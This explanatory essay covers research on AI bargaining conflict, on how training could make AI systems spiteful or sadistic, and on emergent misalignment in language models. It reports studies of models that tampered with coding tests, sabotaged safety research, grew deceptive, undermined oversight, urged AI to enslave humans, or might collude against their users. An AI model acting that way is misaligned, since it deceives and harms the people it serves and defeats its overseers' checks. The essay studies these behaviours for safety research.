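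A surrogate goal offers the least protection against an opponent with malicious preferences. A sadistic opponent would lose something by switching its threat to the surrogate goal, since filling a data centre with digits wouldn't cause the suffering it wants. A spiteful one might switch if doing so would frustrate the threatened AI just as much. Reducing sadism in one AI could therefore make surrogate goals in another more effective. Taylor mentions a project to give language models surrogate goals and check how this affects their capabilities, alignment and response to other threats.

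### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI), an idea Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. An SPI is a rule *f* that maps the strategies **p** that agents would otherwise have used to new strategies *f*(**p**). For every **p** in some wide set, no agent must do worse under *f*(**p**) than under **p**. The change is "safe" because the agents don't have to know beforehand how they would have bargained.

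Another example is a simulated war. A and B make the same demands as before, but they agree that if the talks fail, they will simulate the war and abide by the result. The winner takes all 100 units, because nothing was destroyed. Each agent now expects 50 units if the talks fail, instead of 30, without having to agree on a fair division. DiGiovanni suggests single combat as a historical precedent, although he thinks the differences matter.

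A less ambitious version doesn't prevent the conflict but makes it less destructive. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One insists on a half share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Both keep these demands, but agree that if the demands clash, they will each try to seize power without using a doomsday device. This may still be a disaster for everyone else, but both systems prefer it to the device being set off.

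Such an arrangement could go wrong in the 100-unit example. Once a breakdown is worth 50 units to each agent, neither has any reason to accept less than 50. The range from 30 to 70 shrinks to a single point, and most talks will end in the simulation. That does no harm if both agents honour the result. But if one agent made tougher demands because it expected a simulation, and the other refuses to take part, they are more likely to fight a real war than if nobody had thought of SPIs.

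DiGiovanni proposes that agents join an SPI only if doing so won't lead the others to demand more. He considers two versions of this condition. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand it would have made if its opponent had stayed out of the SPI. Foreknowledge independence is stricter and requires the demand to be the same as if the agent had known in advance that its opponent would stay out. For example, an agent that demands 60% whether or not its opponent joins satisfies participation independence, but it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that the opponent wouldn't join. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

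Agents might also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement (SPI) to use. If A expects to do well in a simulated war, B may insist on a coin toss, and they then have to bargain over which to use. A 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and no agent would end up worse off than if it had given in completely to the others' demands. But the proof assumes that the agents commit simultaneously and can verify what the others would have done in different circumstances. It also assumes that they don't expect those who refuse an SPI to bargain harder against those who accept one. DiGiovanni acknowledges that one of the paper's algorithms needs fixing because it makes an unconditional offer that an opponent could exploit. SPIs would clearly help if everyone adopted them, but researchers haven't fully shown that self-interested agents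 would do so.

Developers could also remove this option by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval, a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks it would add very little risk. That seems right only if the AI can be relied on to judge when the exception applies. CLR also plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts and isn't sure how much those failures would reveal about future systems.

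### Would very capable AI systems simply settle?

Powerful AI systems might be capable enough to avoid these mistakes by inspecting each other's code, which would reveal many secrets, and by making binding commitments that human governments can't. An AI in a Prisoner's Dilemma could commit to cooperating if and only if its opponent has made the same commitment, and the opponent could check that it had. If two AI systems can solve both the information problem and the commitment problem, Fearon's argument implies that they will settle, unless they are so spiteful or so fond of risk that no settlement appeals to them.

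DiGiovanni replies that the power to make commitments also creates a new way for conflict to start. Suppose A and B can each lock a successor into demanding 60 units. If only one does so, the other's best response is to accept 40, which is still better than war. If neither does, they split the units evenly, and if both do, they fight and get 30 each on average. When neither can see the other's choice in time to respond, locking in the demand has the higher expected payoff if the other is less than 50% likely to do the same. In the symmetric equilibrium, each locks in the demand half the time, so they go to war one time in four.

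Making the commitment conditional may not help. A could promise to withdraw its demand if it discovers that B has made an incompatible one. But B could exploit this promise by locking in a high demand, so A may keep its commitment unconditional. Faster verification would shorten the delay in which both can commit blindly, so the objection is weaker in the period when AI systems can already bind themselves but can't yet check each other quickly.

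*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that aligning AI systems with their operators wouldn't adequately address this danger, and that people can't safely leave it for the systems to solve. It says developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted systems that will succeed them. DiGiovanni accepts much of the objection for SPIs. He expects AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe to use SPIs by default. His case for working on SPIs now rests on the chance that early systems or their developers will rule them out first, which is a narrower claim than that powerful AI systems will tend to fight.

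The example with A and B also leaves out everything that depends on having many agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes conflict from miscoordination, in which agents fail to work together even though their goals are compatible, and from collusion, in which they cooperate when people don't want them to. Two of its seven risk factors, information asymmetries and commitment problems, are close to Fearon's main causes of war. The others are network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, emergent agency and multi-agent security. Some of these could persist however well each system bargains. For example, if developers keep copying whichever AI negotiator wins the most for its owner, aggressive negotiators could spread even though everyone would be better off without them. Collusion complicates Taylor's list of beneficial capabilities, because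 AI systems that are very good at reaching agreements with each other could also agree to work against the people they are supposed to serve.

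## Spite, vengefulness, punitiveness and sadism, and how training could produce them

The bargaining examples used a single number, *s*, for how much an agent minds its rival doing well. That number doesn't distinguish between motives that would lead a powerful AI to act very differently. It also doesn't explain why an AI would have any such motive if nobody intended it to.

### What the agent ultimately wants

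The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on spite defines it as an intrinsic motivation, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. The agent wants this for its own sake. The conditions may be narrow, so a spiteful agent can be harmless most of the time. It may be spiteful towards everyone, members of one group, or only agents that it thinks have done wrong. Some researchers instead define spite by behaviour, as harming others at a loss to oneself. *What is malevolence* adopts this definition for humans. An agent that loses nothing by harming others can be spiteful only in the Center's sense.

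Vengefulness is spite towards supposed wrongdoers. Taylor limits it to agents that the system believes have wronged or harmed it, while the Center's essay also includes those it believes have broken some norm. Under the wider definition, an AI could want to hurt many more people, including some who have never had anything to do with it. Both definitions depend on what the system believes, so an innocent person can also be a target.

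Punitiveness, the tendency towards disproportionately large punishments, can have different causes. An AI adviser that recommends ten years in prison for shoplifting is punitive whether it wants thieves to be miserable or overestimates how many thefts the sentence will prevent. Better evidence about deterrence would change its advice only in the second case. An agent can also be vengeful without being punitive, if it wants to harm offenders for its own sake but never inflicts more harm than they caused.

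*Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, either always or in a particular context. Psychologists often define it by enjoyment, but Buhler's definition also covers someone who wants an enemy to suffer because he thinks the enemy deserves it, even if he takes no pleasure in the suffering. The definition can therefore apply to an AI that may feel nothing. It also excludes much behaviour that only looks sadistic. For example, a spectator at a bullfight may enjoy an impressive performance without caring whether the bull suffers.

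### Cases that separate the traits

Suppose a saboteur secretly corrupts a scientist's data so that her life's work fails, and she dies believing it succeeded. If he was purely spiteful, he got what he wanted, because his aim was to frustrate her goal. A sadist would have gained nothing unless she found out. Buhler also describes a mixture, "spiteful sadism", in which someone wants a person to suffer from the frustration of a goal or principle. His example is a meat-eater who makes a show of his meals because he enjoys upsetting a vegetarian.

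A spiteful AI could frustrate nearly everything people want by killing them all quickly, which would be a catastrophe but not an s-risk. A sadistic AI, by contrast, would have a reason to keep its victims alive and to create more of them. Spite could still lead to an s-risk, since almost every sentient being wants not to suffer, and tormenting them frustrates that desire for as long as the torment continues.

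A torturer who only wants a password has none of these motives. Like an extorter, he would accept the same gain without the suffering, and he stops once he has the password. If he continues, he must have some other reason. The danger from a similarly motivated AI would depend on what it happens to need.

Punishers are harder to classify because retribution and deterrence can look the same. Someone who punishes when there is nobody left to deter is usually a retributivist, who thinks wrongdoers ought to suffer. But some deterrence works only if the punisher has committed to it in advance. Suppose an AI has promised to retaliate against any attack, and an attack comes that leaves nobody else to deter. If the AI retaliates, it may be a retributivist, or it may only be keeping the promise that was supposed to prevent the attack. According to the Center's essay, developers might in principle want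 AI systems to follow such policies, but training them to do so is difficult in practice.

A better test uses an offender who couldn't have known about the policy. The policy can't have influenced him, so an AI that cares only about deterrence has little reason to punish him, while one that values retribution has as much reason as ever. A researcher would have to make sure the AI believed the offender couldn't have known, and that it didn't think others were watching.

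### The same traits in people

People with one "dark" personality trait tend to have others. In data on 1,261 people, Moshagen and colleagues (2018) found that spitefulness correlated .74 with psychopathy and .59 with sadism. They proposed that a single dark factor, D, underlies all these traits. Hilbig, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Dispositional Essence of Proactive Social Preferences*, note that D predicts many kinds of behaviour in which people gain at others' expense. Much of this behaviour is ruthlessly selfish, and a thoroughly selfish person may have no wish for anyone to suffer.

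With a correlation of .59, a person can also score high on one trait and low on the other, because differences in sadism account for only about 35% of the differences in spitefulness (0.59² ≈ 0.35). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain*, Buckels and colleagues let people blast an innocent opponent with white noise. Among participants who scored high on a dark trait, only the sadists turned up the noise when they realised that the opponent wouldn't fight back. They were also the only ones willing to spend extra time and energy for the chance to blast the opponent.

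Milder forms of malice seem to be fairly common. *What is malevolence* analyses a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and about 21% would take a punch if someone they disliked got two. In a German survey in 2021, roughly 12% said they take revenge for a serious wrong. Answers to single questions like these are weak evidence, since some people will have been joking and others will have hidden what they think. The questions also concern "some people", a person one dislikes or someone who has done wrong, rather than everyone, which fits the Center's view that vengefulness is ubiquitous in humans and unconditional spite is rare.

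We can't infer from these figures how likely an AI is to be spiteful. Genes and upbringing may explain why the traits go together in people, and an AI has neither. But human evolution shows that selection for something else, in this case survival and reproduction, can produce minds that want to harm others for its own sake. The correlations are more relevant to language models, which learn from what people write. For these models, though, the correlations that matter are those in text, which may be stronger in fiction than in life because a spiteful villain is usually cruel and dishonest as well.

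### Spite as a commitment

The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay suggests four ways in which training could favour spite. One is that spite could serve as a commitment device, since others may give way to an agent that they expect to fight even when fighting would badly harm it. The agent's preference still counts as spite, because the gain only explains why training favoured it. The agent doesn't have to know or care about this explanation. It wants its rival to lose as an end in itself, and will go on wanting this when it has nothing more to gain.

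Economists have studied the idea with models in which evolution selects preferences instead of actions. Each agent does what best serves its preferences, and the preferences that bring the highest actual payoffs spread. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, uses a game that can describe two firms selling the same product. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus the total number of units the firms make. A selfish firm maximises its own profit. A spiteful firm maximises its own profit minus a third of its rival's.

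| Firms | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 16 | 16 |
| A spiteful, B selfish and aware of it | 17.28 | 12.96 |
| Both spiteful | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| A spiteful, B selfish and unaware of it | 15.56 | 13.33 |

Two selfish firms make 4 units each. If A is spiteful and B knows it, B expects A to produce more and cuts its own output to 3.6. A then makes 4.8 units and earns more than it did when it was selfish. Selection then favors spite in B too, because it raises B's profit from 12.96 to 13.5. Spite therefore spreads until both firms have it, and both earn less than they did when both were selfish.

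Possajennikov (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*, worked out what weight on the other agent's payoff is evolutionarily stable in this game. If each unit one agent makes changes what the other earns per unit by κ, the stable weight is κ/(2 − κ). In the example κ is −1, so the weight is −1/3, the figure used above. If each firm's activity helped the other, κ would be positive and evolution would favour altruism.

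*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) extended this kind of analysis to a much wider class of games. Whether altruism or spite spreads depends partly on whether more effort by one agent makes extra effort by the other less worthwhile. Effort has this effect in the market example and in Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The more likely one driver is to keep going, the less the other gains by doing the same. A driver who is known to hate losing more than he fears a crash has an advantage, unless the other driver is like him.

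The commitment works only if others can see it. In the last row of the table, B doesn't know that A is spiteful and keeps making 4 units, so A's extra output lowers the price without making B produce less, and A earns less than a selfish firm would. Possajennikov found in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* that only selfish preferences are stable when agents lack this information. Animals and people can hide what they want, and often have reason to. AI systems that could inspect each other's code might come closer to the conditions in which spite is an advantage.

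An agent can also commit to a fixed action instead of adjusting to its rival. If B makes 4 units no matter what A is like, a selfish A earns 16 and a spiteful A only 15.56. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that spite is no longer the only stable outcome once agents can commit in this way. Working out the best response to each rival also takes more effort than always doing the same thing, so in a single game even a tiny penalty for effort leaves the fixed action as the only stable strategy.

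The advantage can reverse across many games, because an agent needs a different fixed action for each game, while one preference can guide it in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated this with small populations that played two games. When the penalty for each extra rule was large enough, the populations usually settled on altruism or spite. In one set of runs, which paired a strongly competitive game with a mildly cooperative one, spite was close to its full strength even when the competitive game made up only about a tenth of play. But the penalty they used was roughly the lowest that still produced this kind of outcome, and they concede that even this might look unrealistically high.

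An AI that negotiates in many kinds of dispute is in a similar position to an agent that plays many games. A general wish to see opponents lose might be easier to learn than thousands of separate rules about when to stand firm. That depends on how hard each is for a neural network to represent, which the simulations can't show.

Agents that recognise each other may also be able to take over spiteful populations. Two spiteful firms earn 13.5 each, but they could earn 18 each if both made only 3 units. A newcomer that made 4.5 units against spiteful firms and 3 against its own kind would do as well as the others in most encounters and much better in a few. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that such a strategy may be too complicated to spread. That reply is probably weaker for AI, because copies of the same model may recognise each other easily.

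### Harming rivals to score higher

Training can also reward harm directly, even when the harm doesn't change how rivals behave. Suppose an act lowers an agent's score by 1 point and one rival's score by 3. If developers select agents by each agent's score alone, selection will remove the act. If they select by each agent's score minus the average score of its rivals, the act changes this difference by −1 + 3/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of agents.

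| Number of agents | Change in own score | Change in rivals' average | Change in relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.67 |

Suppose selection favours agents that score above their rivals' average, and an agent can give up 1 point to make one rival lose 3. With two agents, selection favours this act even though it leaves both worse off. With more than four, selection disfavours it, because the harm to one rival lowers the average by less than the point the agent gives up. But if the act makes every rival lose 3 points, for instance by spoiling something they all use, the agent's relative score rises by 2 however many rivals it has.

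The Center's essay uses a different rule, in which only the highest scorer survives. Which rival the agent hurts then matters more than how many rivals it has. Suppose the agent has 10 points, the leader has 11 and eight others have 5 each. If the agent gives up 1 point to lower the leader's score by 3, it wins 9 to 8, even though its lead over the average shrinks.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. An agent that wants to win and an agent that wants its opponent to lose will therefore choose the same moves and get the same scores, so training on such games selects neither for nor against the malicious motive. Contests between teams might produce a narrower malice, in which an agent cooperates with its own side and wants to harm everyone else. The essay compares this with human hostility to outsiders, which may have evolved in competition between groups.

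Selection rewards harmful behaviour in all these examples, but several motives could produce that behaviour. An agent that cared only about its ranking would make the same sacrifices to hurt a rival, but it would have no reason to do so once it was no longer ranked. The essay argues that "harm the others" is a simple goal that fits the training scores well, so an agent might learn it instead. To learn that goal, the agent would need some idea of what other agents want. The essay predicts that such goals are more likely when others' preferences are easy to observe, and a rival's falling score is a poor guide to its preferences unless the rival wants points.

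### Punishments that training never tests

A policy of harsh punishment can survive training because the punishment is never carried out. Suppose two agents interact over many rounds. In each round, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, and an agent that betrays a cooperating partner gets 5. Refusing to cooperate for the next two rounds is enough to deter betrayal, because the traitor would get 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points over three rounds instead of the 9 it would have earned by cooperating. A much harsher policy, which game theorists call "grim trigger", is to cooperate until the partner betrays once and then never cooperate with that partner again.

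If every agent in training follows grim trigger, none has a reason to betray, and all earn 3 points a round. They would earn the same with the two-round punishment, so the scores can't lead training to prefer the milder policy. The difference appears only later, perhaps when a garbled message looks like a betrayal. Agents with the milder policy then each lose 2 points a round for two rounds before cooperating again, but agents with grim trigger each lose 2 points a round for as long as they deal with each other.

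The Center's essay calls this a toy example. Agents in real training make mistakes and try things at random, so some betrayals will probably occur and the endless punishment will reduce the agents' rewards. The problem is more likely to persist for provocations too rare or extreme to come up in training, which are also the ones that would matter most in a conflict between powerful systems.

Grim trigger makes an agent punitive, but the agent may just be following a rule, without wanting its partner to suffer. The essay suggests one way the rule could become a motive. A wish to harm wrongdoers may be simpler than a calculation of how much punishment will deter them, so if training tends to find simple solutions, it might find vengefulness first.

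### Learning malice from people

An AI can also learn spite from human examples. If it learns to imitate a negotiator who often retaliates even when he gains nothing by it, it could predict his behaviour well by assuming that he wants to retaliate. Human ratings could have the same effect. If raters preferred answers that rebuked a rude customer, an AI trained to please them might infer that they value retaliation.

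An AI could learn spiteful behavior by imitating people who aren't spiteful. The Center's essay mentions that human negotiators often make a "fixed-pie error", overestimating how much they must lose for the other side to gain. Someone who makes this mistake may block a concession that would not have hurt him. An AI trained on many such negotiations could learn to routinely withhold things from the other side, even when it knows that both could gain.

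The fourth route in the essay covers any other failure of generalisation, including cases where a slight pressure towards spite in training grows into something much stronger. Human revenge may have developed in this way. It probably evolved because it deters attacks, but people don't seem to have deterrence in mind when they take it. The essay cites a review by Jackson and colleagues (2019), which describes experiments where people fitted the punishment to the offence and paid less attention to whether it would prevent future harm. In economic games, people also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. Followers of some religions have even imagined endless torment for sinners, which is hard to explain as a way for one person to deter another from cheating him.

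Buhler offers a similar account of sadism. Wanting to see a punishment hurt may have helped people make sure it worked, and wanting enemies to suffer may have helped them intimidate or defeat those enemies. Neither benefit explains why a few people kidnap strangers and torture them in secret, so Buhler suggests that a once-useful motive now operates in situations quite unlike those in which it evolved. These evolutionary stories are plausible but hard to test. If they are right, knowing what a training process rewards isn't enough to predict which situations the resulting motive will operate in.

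The Center on Long-Term Risk's persona agenda suggests that language models learn from their training text which traits tend to occur together, so fine-tuning that strengthens one trait may bring out others that the fine-tuning examples didn't show. A model that learned to be petty towards rivals might also become cruel, because petty characters in its training text are often cruel. The agenda notes that models sometimes become malicious after they learn to exploit flaws in how their trainers score them. This is worrying because a model can learn such exploits in ordinary training for useful skills, even if that training contains no examples of malice.

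### How well language models fit the theory

The evolutionary models assume agents that meet rivals, affect their payoffs and survive or die out depending on the results. Much of a language model's training isn't like this, because in initial training the model predicts existing text and has no rivals that could back down or be hurt.

Later training often compares answers with each other, but this doesn't reward spite, because relative scoring favours harmful acts only if the agents can affect each other. For example, the raters who trained the story-writing model in 2019 chose the best of four continuations, and no continuation could make another one worse. To do better, the model had to write something that people liked more.

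Learning from people and other failures of generalisation therefore explain more about how today's language models could become malicious. However, the persona agenda assumes that the familiar assistant character is roughly a recombination of characters in the training text. It says in a footnote that this is more likely to hold for instruction-following fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, as it can for mathematics or code. Long training of that kind might reward habits that no human character has, which would make knowledge of human personalities less useful for predicting what the model does.

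A model that trains by solving mathematics problems alone has nobody to harm. That would change if developers trained models against each other in games, negotiations or team contests, or trained them to manage a shared resource. The theory suggests that the details of such training matter, not just whether it is competitive. In the points example, the same harmful act raises an agent's relative score when there are two agents but lowers it when there are ten. In the example with two firms, spite benefits a firm only if its rival can see it and respond.

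Each training route could produce some of the four traits more easily than others. Competition for points could teach an AI to want rivals to fail, and making threats that are never tested could make it punitive. Neither gives it much reason to care about suffering, because in most such settings the rival is another program with a score. Sadism requires some concept of suffering, which a language model would get mainly from human writing. An AI trained only on competitive games might therefore become very spiteful without becoming sadistic.

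A harmful tendency that appears during training may disappear before training ends. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay describes two possibilities. In the first, an AI picks up rough motives early in training that later settle into a stable goal it tries to protect, so a short phase of competitive games could have a lasting effect. Critics object that nobody can predict how the early motives will combine, and the essay considers that debate too undeveloped to support a strong conclusion. In the second, the order of training makes little difference, and the result depends on what the training rewards overall and which solutions neural networks tend to find. Early spite would then probably fade if later training didn't reward it, but an AI that adopted a competitive training objective as its own goal could still end up spiteful.

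## What tests on language models have found

Theory suggests several ways training could produce malice, but only experiments can show which of them happen in real models. Researchers cannot stage a conflict between very powerful AI systems, and may never be able to, so Taylor wants tests that at least make correct predictions across the situations researchers can check. They could place some trust in a questionnaire about revenge, for example, if its scores also predicted how models behaved in bargaining games and long role-plays. They would still have to judge how far to trust its predictions about a real conflict.

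### Testing the tests

One of Taylor's checks is to measure the same property by different methods. If a model scores high on a questionnaire about spite but never gives up points to hurt a rival in a game, the two tests can't both be good measures of spite. Researchers could then see which one better predicts what the model does in a third setting. Another check is to change the wording slightly. If a model recommends prison for "theft" but a fine for "stealing", its answers depend more on the wording than on how punitive it is. Taylor also suggests searching for answers that a test would misread. For example, a test for cruel language would flag a villain's speech written for a novelist and miss a polite letter recommending torture.

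A good test can also stop working. If developers reward a model for its score, the model may learn to pass the test without losing the trait. A more advanced system might behave well in tests because it expects to gain from being trusted. Examining the model's internals could help, but in 2024 Taylor considered such methods too immature and planned to rely mostly on behaviour.

A good result in *Welfare Diplomacy*, the board-game setting mentioned earlier, would show only that a model can find cooperative solutions and coordinate on them. Researchers would need another test to find out whether it tends to escalate.

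Punitiveness is especially easy to mismeasure. Suppose four players have 20 points each and choose how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by 60% and is split equally, so a player gets back only 0.4 points for each point he puts in, and keeping all 20 leaves him 12 points better off than contributing them. Players can also spend points to take points from each other. If a model takes 15 points from a free-rider, it makes free-riding unprofitable, which is ordinary norm enforcement. But it could also take 15 points from someone who contributed everything, which punishes cooperation. A test that only counts points taken would score both the same, so researchers also have to record whom the model punishes.

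A low count of punishments can also mislead. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with ordinary language models in six economic games about cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce norms. Judged by how often they punished, they would look more merciful, but a selfish model also has a reason not to punish cheats if it loses points by doing so.

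### Broad malice from narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, including researchers from CLR, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the work, the model then wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. When a user asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect emergent misalignment and reports it in several models, with misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

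Other groups have reproduced emergent misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another model score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Depending on the model and the subject, 17% to 35% of answers were misaligned. When the same models were fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects, the rate never exceeded 0.5%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned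 answers from zero to about 41% and lowered its score on a separate test of honesty from 56% to 46%.

Training on harmless data can also make a model misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research that describes misalignment in human terms, reports that a model fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones, or 5.9%. For a model fine-tuned on scatological preferences, the rate was 4.5%. Both rates are close to the 4% that another group found after training a model on deliberately bad code.

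These small rates are hard to interpret. Nearly a quarter of the 1,200 answers from the model with aesthetic preferences were too incoherent to count. Odd data may make a model slightly malicious, or fine-tuning may have made the model's answers worse in general, and a few happened to read as hostile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the usual score can count a loss of capability as a change in behaviour. The score also depends on which model judges the answers, where the cut-off is and which questions the researchers ask. Two models with similar scores can behave quite differently, and a low score can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour.

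The change may also be shallow. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers made models misaligned and found that a few good examples seemed to cure them almost at once. Most of this quick recovery came from a difference in answer length in the training data. After removing that difference, the researchers could move the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. They conclude that the effect is much more brittle than earlier work implied, and that some of it may reflect surface features of the data and the tests. Larger effects, like those Vetter and colleagues found in all four of their models, are harder to dismiss this way because their comparison models had trained on the same subjects, but even these effects could be shallow.

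A fine-tuned model's misalignment also varies a good deal from one question to another, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). The model's internal response to a question before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted whether that question would bring out a bad answer afterwards. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly builds on tendencies the model already has.

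### Cheating on coding tasks

Few developers would choose to train a model on insecure code, but many reward models for solving coding problems. A model can sometimes get that reward by cheating, for instance by tampering with the tests its program has to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the model tried to sabotage safety research when Anthropic used it to help with that work on a real codebase.

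This result is more worrying than the one with insecure code, because it came from a kind of training that developers use and because the model acted on a codebase instead of only answering questions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes a related study, in which models became misaligned after fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking.

The effect doesn't always appear, however. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI to cheat on real coding problems. The models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but gave no misaligned answers on the main test. Attempts with other models have also had mixed results, and some models have learned to cheat on many kinds of coding task without becoming noticeably malicious. These models may have learned separate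 tricks without taking on the character of someone who cheats.

### The persona hypothesis

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) explains these findings by distinguishing between a model learning tricks and a model taking on a character. In CLR's account, models learn from human writing which traits go together, and so acquire "latent personas". Later training strengthens one of these, the helpful assistant. If fine-tuning then rewards a trait that the assistant lacks, the model can fit the new examples by moving towards a character that has it, and so picks up that character's other traits too.

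A toy calculation shows how this might work. Suppose a model starts out treating a helpful assistant as 1,000 times more likely than a malicious one to be the author of its answers, and a malicious author is three times as likely as a helpful one to write each insecure answer in the training data. Seven such answers multiply the odds of a malicious author by 3⁷, or 2,187, which makes the malicious author about twice as likely as the helpful one. But if the user had asked for flawed code to use in a lesson, a helpful author would have been just as likely to write it, and the odds would stay the same however many examples there were. This fits an earlier finding, which Tan and colleagues set out to explain, that insecure code causes less misalignment when the request gives an educational reason for it.

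Neural networks don't calculate odds in this way, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why the model becomes malicious rather than careless. Carelessness explains insecure code about as well as malice does, and it is much more common. It is also easier to explain a change of character after the fact than to predict which character a given dataset will bring out.

### Looking for characters inside the model

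Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks these lists into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject or tone. Wang and colleagues started with 2.1 million features and picked out 1,000 that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. They then strengthened each one in the original model to see which would make it misaligned.

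The most effective feature, called the "toxic persona", responds mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Weakening it in models that had become misaligned made them behave better. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones. Several of the other leading features were related to sarcasm, satire or fiction.

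The researchers also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and gets a score for each. When they rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, it became misaligned. This is good evidence for the persona hypothesis, because a score contains much less information than a written example. If scores alone can bring out broad malice, the model probably already had some representation of it. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

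Vetter and colleagues repeated the search for features in their four models. About one in five of the features they selected caused misalignment when strengthened. The feature with the largest effect, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, whereas fine-tuning had never raised the rate above 35%. In the other three models, they also tried 50 features chosen at random, which had almost no effect.

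Next, they searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents, which fits the persona hypothesis. But fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned. It worked much better after another model turned them into questions and answers. Wang and colleagues similarly found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or training had made it slightly incoherent.

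Text about villains doesn't by itself make a model behave like one. The form of the text matters, perhaps because an answer in a conversation is evidence about the assistant, while a passage in a novel is evidence only about its characters. Harmful text in a prompt can also lead to misaligned answers to unrelated questions without any fine-tuning, and *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that this effect, too, depends on whether the text is presented as an example of how to answer or as a document.

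Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that they could also control traits through "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil. Evans, who took part in that work, compares this kind of control to a knob for turning evil up or down, but other results contradict the implication that evil is a single quantity. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas strengthening one of the sarcasm features did make it less accurate. Models trained on insecure code talked more about wanting control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. S-risk researchers would want to know which features, if any, correspond to cruelty in particular.

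In emergent misalignment, the leap from bad code to general malice may seem large only to people. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) explores this possibility by measuring how similar bad code and malice are in the model's own representations. It also cites Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task, such as writing code.

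### Asking for the trait during training

Tan and colleagues, most of them at CLR, found a way to influence which traits spread, which they call inoculation prompting. They add to the training data an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction after training.

In a simple demonstration, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

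The same method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples, then tested the models without it. This greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, so those trained on insecure code continued to write it.

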